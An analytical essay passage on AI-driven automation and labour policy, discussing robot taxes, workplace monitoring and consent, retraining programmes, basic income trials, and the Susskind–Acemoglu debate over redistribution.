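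A harder problem for Reich is that one tool can augment some workers and replace others. Autor (2024) hopes that AI will let people with basic professional training make decisions now reserved for doctors and lawyers. A nurse who could diagnose more illnesses would become more valuable, but a doctor who used to see those patients might lose work. There is no obvious way to classify such software as one or the other. Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the tax paper, doubted that tax officials could tell the two kinds apart and expected companies to relabel their purchases to get the better rate.

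A general tax on software and equipment avoids the labeling problem, but it makes the nurse's tool more expensive too. It could also reduce employment. Zwick cited research in which companies that bought more equipment because of tax breaks went on to spend more on wages, though another study found that such companies employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Katz pointed to French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition. If the same is true in the United States, a tax that discouraged automation in those industries would hurt the workers it was meant to protect. A payroll tax cut has neither drawback, which is another reason to prefer that half of Reich's proposal.

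Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to bring mostly so-so automation and employers to undervalue what experienced workers know. Gans disputes both assumptions. He argues that AI assistants had already made programmers much more productive, and that companies will reorganize around AI only when the gain is large, because doing so is difficult. He also saw no evidence that employers were short-sighted, since hospitals had kept their radiologists. He still worries that too few people have a say in how companies use the technology.

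Acemoglu still does not hold this view. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55 percent over the next decade, and that companies could profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. Now that agents can finish a day's programming on their own, these figures are hard to defend unless agents remain largely confined to software. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) again called for redirecting the technology, this time under the name "pro-worker AI." In an August interview with Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), Acemoglu called AI dangerous but said that giving in to fear was the worst response.

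Brynjolfsson's recent work gives some support to the idea that the choice between augmentation and replacement matters. In the job satisfaction study he cited in March 2026, AI helped people who kept their jobs. In the first version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to augment it. This is a correlation across occupations, so it does not show whether a policy could move an occupation from one group to the other.

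If Gans is right about productivity, steering automation through taxes will become harder. A tax change alters an employer's decision only when the worker and the machine cost nearly the same. If an agent could do the $50,000 job for $10,000 a year, the worker would cost five times as much even if the government abolished every tax on labor. Daniel Susskind, another respondent in the Boston Review forum, urged governments to prepare in case steering fails.

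## Worker power, retraining and basic income

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein also want to protect workers while employers automate, and to help those who lose their jobs. Several reviewers thought *System Error* was weak on remedies. In The Wall Street Journal's *After the Disruption* (2021), Frank Rose called most of them "so high-minded and general that you have to wonder whether they'll work." Rose was judging the whole book and wrote mainly about social media, privacy and antitrust. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Reboot Required*, the reviewer called the sections on automation and algorithmic bias decent overviews by authors who "struggle to outline clear policy proposals." Kara Swisher, in *What went wrong with Big Tech*, thought the book well written but superficial.

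A fair test of the complaint is whether the proposals make clear who would have to do what. Reich's tax proposal easily meets that test, since Congress would cut one tax and raise another. His ideas about monitoring at work are less definite.

### Bossware and consent

In his July 2021 interview with Stanford HAI, Reich said that bossware is often running before employees know about it. Examples of bossware include cameras that track a worker's attention and programs that check whether someone is on task. The pandemic made matters worse, because companies rushed to adopt remote-work tools with built-in monitoring and never discussed whether they wanted the monitoring.

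Reich was also concerned about automated scheduling. Employers used to bear the risk of slow business, because they paid staff for a shift whether or not customers came. Software that assigns shifts according to demand moves this risk to the workers. Suppose a café pays two people $15 an hour for a four-hour afternoon, and rain keeps the customers away. With a fixed schedule, the owner still pays $120 in wages. If the software cancels the shift that morning, the owner saves the $120 and each worker loses $60, perhaps after paying for child care. A chain with hundreds of cafés can bear this risk more easily than a worker with one job, because its busy cafés make up for its slow ones.

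The saving is real, since nobody gains from two people standing in an empty café. The problem is that the workers pay for it, and a law can change that. Seattle's law makes clear what employers must do and how much they owe. Since 2017, it has required large retail and food chains to post schedules two weeks ahead and to pay workers for half of any hours cut after that. In the example, each worker would get $30. The sociologists Kristen Harknett, Daniel Schneider and Véronique Irwin reported in 2021 that the law had improved workers' sleep, happiness and economic security.

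Reich's other objections concern privacy and dignity. He asked whether people want employers to know how long they spend in the restroom, or to log a personal email and deduct the time from their pay. Dignity is a separate concern from privacy, because even a worker with nothing to hide may find it degrading to have every pause scored. Reich also disliked evaluations based on maximum time on task, with no room for trust or collaboration. This repeats the book's criticism of optimization, since someone who stops to help a colleague is doing a good job but gets a worse score.

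But some monitoring protects people. Federal rules require most long-haul truck drivers to use electronic logs, which help enforce limits on driving hours. A ban on monitoring would therefore be too blunt. Reich instead wanted more awareness of bossware, a role for affected workers in developing products, and monitoring introduced "through a consensual practice, rather than at the discretion of the employer alone."

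Consent is hard to interpret when refusing may cost someone their job. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*, argue that people are normally free to leave an employer only if they submit to another one. In Basic Income Today's *The UBI Maze*, a reviewer imagines a closely monitored worker who takes comfort in the freedom to find a better job, then hears the same stories from friends who work elsewhere. If every warehouse in a town uses similar software, a signed consent form is weak evidence of what the workers want, because they can't refuse as easily as an engineer with three job offers.

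Reich recognizes this problem for consumers, as his pothole comparison showed, and he repeated the point at a launch event described in the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021). According to a computer-generated online summary of their book, Reich and his colleagues also criticize the "notice and choice" approach to online privacy, where users consent to terms of service they can barely understand. Workplace monitoring forms work the same way, except that workers who refuse to sign may also lose their wages. By Reich and his colleagues' reasoning, workers should either decide together or have legal protections they cannot sign away.

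Unions are an obvious way to decide together, but Reich did not mention them or collective bargaining in either of his 2021 interviews with Stanford HAI, and Reich, Sahami and Weinstein do not mention them in their joint summary. They do take an interest in labor law. According to a review in the Washington Free Beacon, one of the heroes of *System Error* is Lorena Gonzalez, a California legislator who pushed to reclassify Uber and Lyft drivers. The reviewer saw Gonzalez as an example of the mindless optimization the authors condemn, because many gig workers opposed the law. In 2020 the companies won an exemption for their drivers through a ballot measure.

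German law defines consent more exactly. Third Bit's *Control and Alternatives* explains that at any German company with over 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' side can break a tie. Another rule matters more for bossware. Where employees have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors their behavior or performance, and a conciliation board settles any dispute. This rule makes clear who consents and what happens if they refuse. In the United States, where unions represent about 6 percent of private-sector workers, most employees have no body that could consent for them, so legislators would have to create one.

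Reich's idea of involving workers in product development has a similar gap. At the museum event, Sahami said companies should scrap a technology if prototypes reveal problems they cannot fix. Workers would have influence if their objections could lead a company to do this. But companies that make bossware sell it to other employers. They have little reason to give a veto to the workers it monitors, who are neither their staff nor their customers. Weinstein suggested that tech employees could push their companies away from harmful practices, especially at companies that need to attract talent. That gives programmers some leverage, though probably less now that AI agents write much of the code, and warehouse workers benefit only if programmers take up their cause.

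### Retraining

In their joint summary, Reich and colleagues call for "broader educational opportunities to reskill the workforce." They do not say there who should provide the training or pay for it. These details matter because American training programs have had very different results.

Between 2011 and 2013, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help from the main federal workforce program. Some could get support from employment counselors, while others could also get money for training. The counselors' help raised earnings, but the offer of training money did not raise them further over the next 30 months. This may be partly because people earn less while they study, and because some of those without the offer found training elsewhere.

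Programs that train people for particular jobs in one industry have done much better. In 2020, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized evaluations of these programs and found that they raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. The programs screen applicants, teach skills that local employers need, and help with problems such as transportation. One of them, Year Up, gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship in fields such as information technology and finance. It cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half.

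In these programs, employers identify the vacancies and offer internships, and a specialist organization selects and trains the applicants. But the results may not carry over to everyone AI displaces, because most participants were low-wage workers or young people starting out, and the organizations turned away applicants they thought unlikely to finish. A 50-year-old truck driver with a mortgage would find it harder to spend a year in training.

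The economist Benjamin Hyman studied workers whose situation was closer to that driver's. They had lost their jobs to foreign competition and applied for federal help, which included retraining. Largely by chance, some applications went to lenient investigators and others to strict ones, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of the decade they no longer earned more per year than the others.

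AI could shorten the time a worker has to recover the cost of retraining. Suppose a $28,000 course raises a worker's earnings by $7,000 a year. It pays for itself in four years, but if software takes over the new job after two, half the cost is lost. Young software developers are now among the workers whose employment has weakened most, though in 2021 programming looked like a sensible choice for someone leaving a declining occupation. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger point out that Amazon spent years promoting computer science to students and has since cut tens of thousands of corporate jobs. They argue that governments still act as if the main task were to prepare more people for the labor market. Some of their evidence is about an older problem. In Britain, 42 percent of university-educated workers outside London are in jobs that do not require a degree, but the figure was already 31 percent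 in 1993.

Hillman and Kirchschlaeger also cite former Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan's observation that workers in the 1990s were too afraid of losing their jobs to demand higher wages. Someone who retrains every few years to stay employable may be in the same position. Training can still help, but it is a poor substitute for bargaining power.

Governments could train people for jobs that the state funds, which would reduce the need to predict what private employers will want. Nurses, carers and social workers do some of the tasks that are hardest to automate, and in many countries the state employs them. Governments would still have to raise carers' pay if they expected displaced professionals to apply.

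### Basic income and what cash can replace

In their joint summary, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein mention universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, only in their question about how people will work 50 years from now, and they do not endorse it there. The remedies in the computer-generated summary of the chapter are stronger safety nets such as unemployment benefits and healthcare, education and retraining, and a rethinking of corporate responsibility, with robot taxes as one example. Basic income is not among them, though so brief a summary could easily omit a discussion of it. Nothing in these accounts supports calling the three men advocates of basic income.

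A basic income might replace the income that displaced workers lose, or free people from having to work at all. Replacing lost income is difficult at the amounts usually proposed. A payment of $1,000 a month would replace less than a quarter of a $50,000 salary. Paying it to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects, although taxes could recover much of this from people who don't need it. An unemployment benefit costs far less because it goes only to people without work, but an official has to decide who qualifies.

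Freeing people from work is even harder, because somebody has to grow food and care for the sick until machines can. In Philosophy Talk's *A World Without Work*, the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, who directed Stanford's Basic Income Lab, similarly doubted that work would ever disappear, since communities will always need things done. The discussion turned to basic income as a safety net, partly because some jobs are demeaning. On this view, cash would give workers the ability to say no, which is missing from Reich's idea of consent.

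The largest recent American test came from OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, got $50 a month for comparison. In July 2024 Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that those who got the larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less per week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, an eighth of the cash they received.

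The reduction in work is a modest drawback if the payments are meant to replace lost income, but a small success if they are meant to free people from work. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues also found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, which is more discouraging for the idea that cash gives workers power. But each recipient was one person in a large labor market, so employers had no reason to improve their offers. They might have to if every worker could afford to refuse them.

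In a newer German trial, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. Researchers reported in April 2025 that recipients still worked about 40 hours a week on average, as the comparison group did. They were also more satisfied with their lives. With so few recipients, the researchers could have missed a change as small as the American one. Recipients in both trials knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep a job. Neither trial shows how people would live on a permanent income if employers no longer needed them.

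Cash can pay the rent and free up time, but it cannot directly provide the company, routine or sense of being useful that many people get from a job. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) treat income and these other benefits as separate problems. If machines push wages down, people will need income from another source, but they could still work for structure, purpose and meaning. The two economists suspect that in the long run society would do better to develop other ways of providing these benefits. That would leave clubs, schools and local governments with a great deal to do, and they would have to work out how, because a basic income law would not cover it.

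### Susskind's case for redistribution

The economist Daniel Susskind, who wants governments to prepare in case steering fails, does not expect work to disappear suddenly. In an extract from his book published by Macmillan, he describes "a gradual withering" and accepts that earlier fears of automation proved wrong. But the labor market is the main way societies share out income, so he regards technological unemployment as an extreme form of existing inequality, in which some people get nothing.

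Acemoglu had written that building shared prosperity "predominantly on redistribution" was a fantasy. In his response for Boston Review, Susskind objected that this would be true only if most people had no work, which Acemoglu did not expect. Susskind thought it more likely that 15 or 20 percent would have no work, and asked whether redistribution could succeed in that case. He compared automation to climate change, where governments try to reduce emissions but also adapt to the warming they fail to prevent. Acemoglu had conceded that redirecting technology "would be difficult at the best of times," yet offered no plan in case it failed.

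A rough calculation supports Susskind on affordability. A fifth of the American labor force is about 34 million people. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost roughly $1 trillion, less than the country spends on Social Security. The government would also lose the taxes those people used to pay on their wages, so it would have to collect more from profits and capital.

Susskind thinks what the government should provide depends on whether people can find meaning outside paid work. If they can't, the state should guarantee jobs. If they can, it could give them an income and help them find other useful activities. He leaned toward the second view, citing figures showing that 53 percent of American workers are "not engaged" in their work, another 13 percent are "actively disengaged," and about 15 million people volunteer in Britain. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bored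 employee may still value the routine and their colleagues' company, and many volunteers have jobs or pensions. The American cash trial also gives some reason for doubt, since recipients used their extra time mainly for leisure.

Acemoglu opposes relying on redistribution partly because, as he argued in the forum, most people would lack a "viable social purpose" without meaningful employment. In *Power and Progress*, he and Simon Johnson also criticized basic income for accepting a future in which a small elite creates the wealth and supports everyone else. This is a serious worry about power. People who live on a government payment can't threaten to strike, as workers can because employers need them, and would depend on voters and politicians to keep the payment going. Susskind acknowledged the difficulty when he asked how a country could maintain social solidarity in such a world, but he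 did not offer an answer.

The two also disagree about how much AI will do. According to Fortune, Acemoglu forecasts that automation will raise GDP by only 1 to 1.5 percent. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion to $450 billion a year, much less than the $1 trillion needed to support Susskind's minority. If Acemoglu is right, AI would create little new wealth to redistribute, but it would also leave few people needing it. If AI displaces workers on the scale Susskind fears because it produces far more at lower cost, there will be much more to share. The obstacle would then be getting the owners of the machines to share it, by persuasion or by law.
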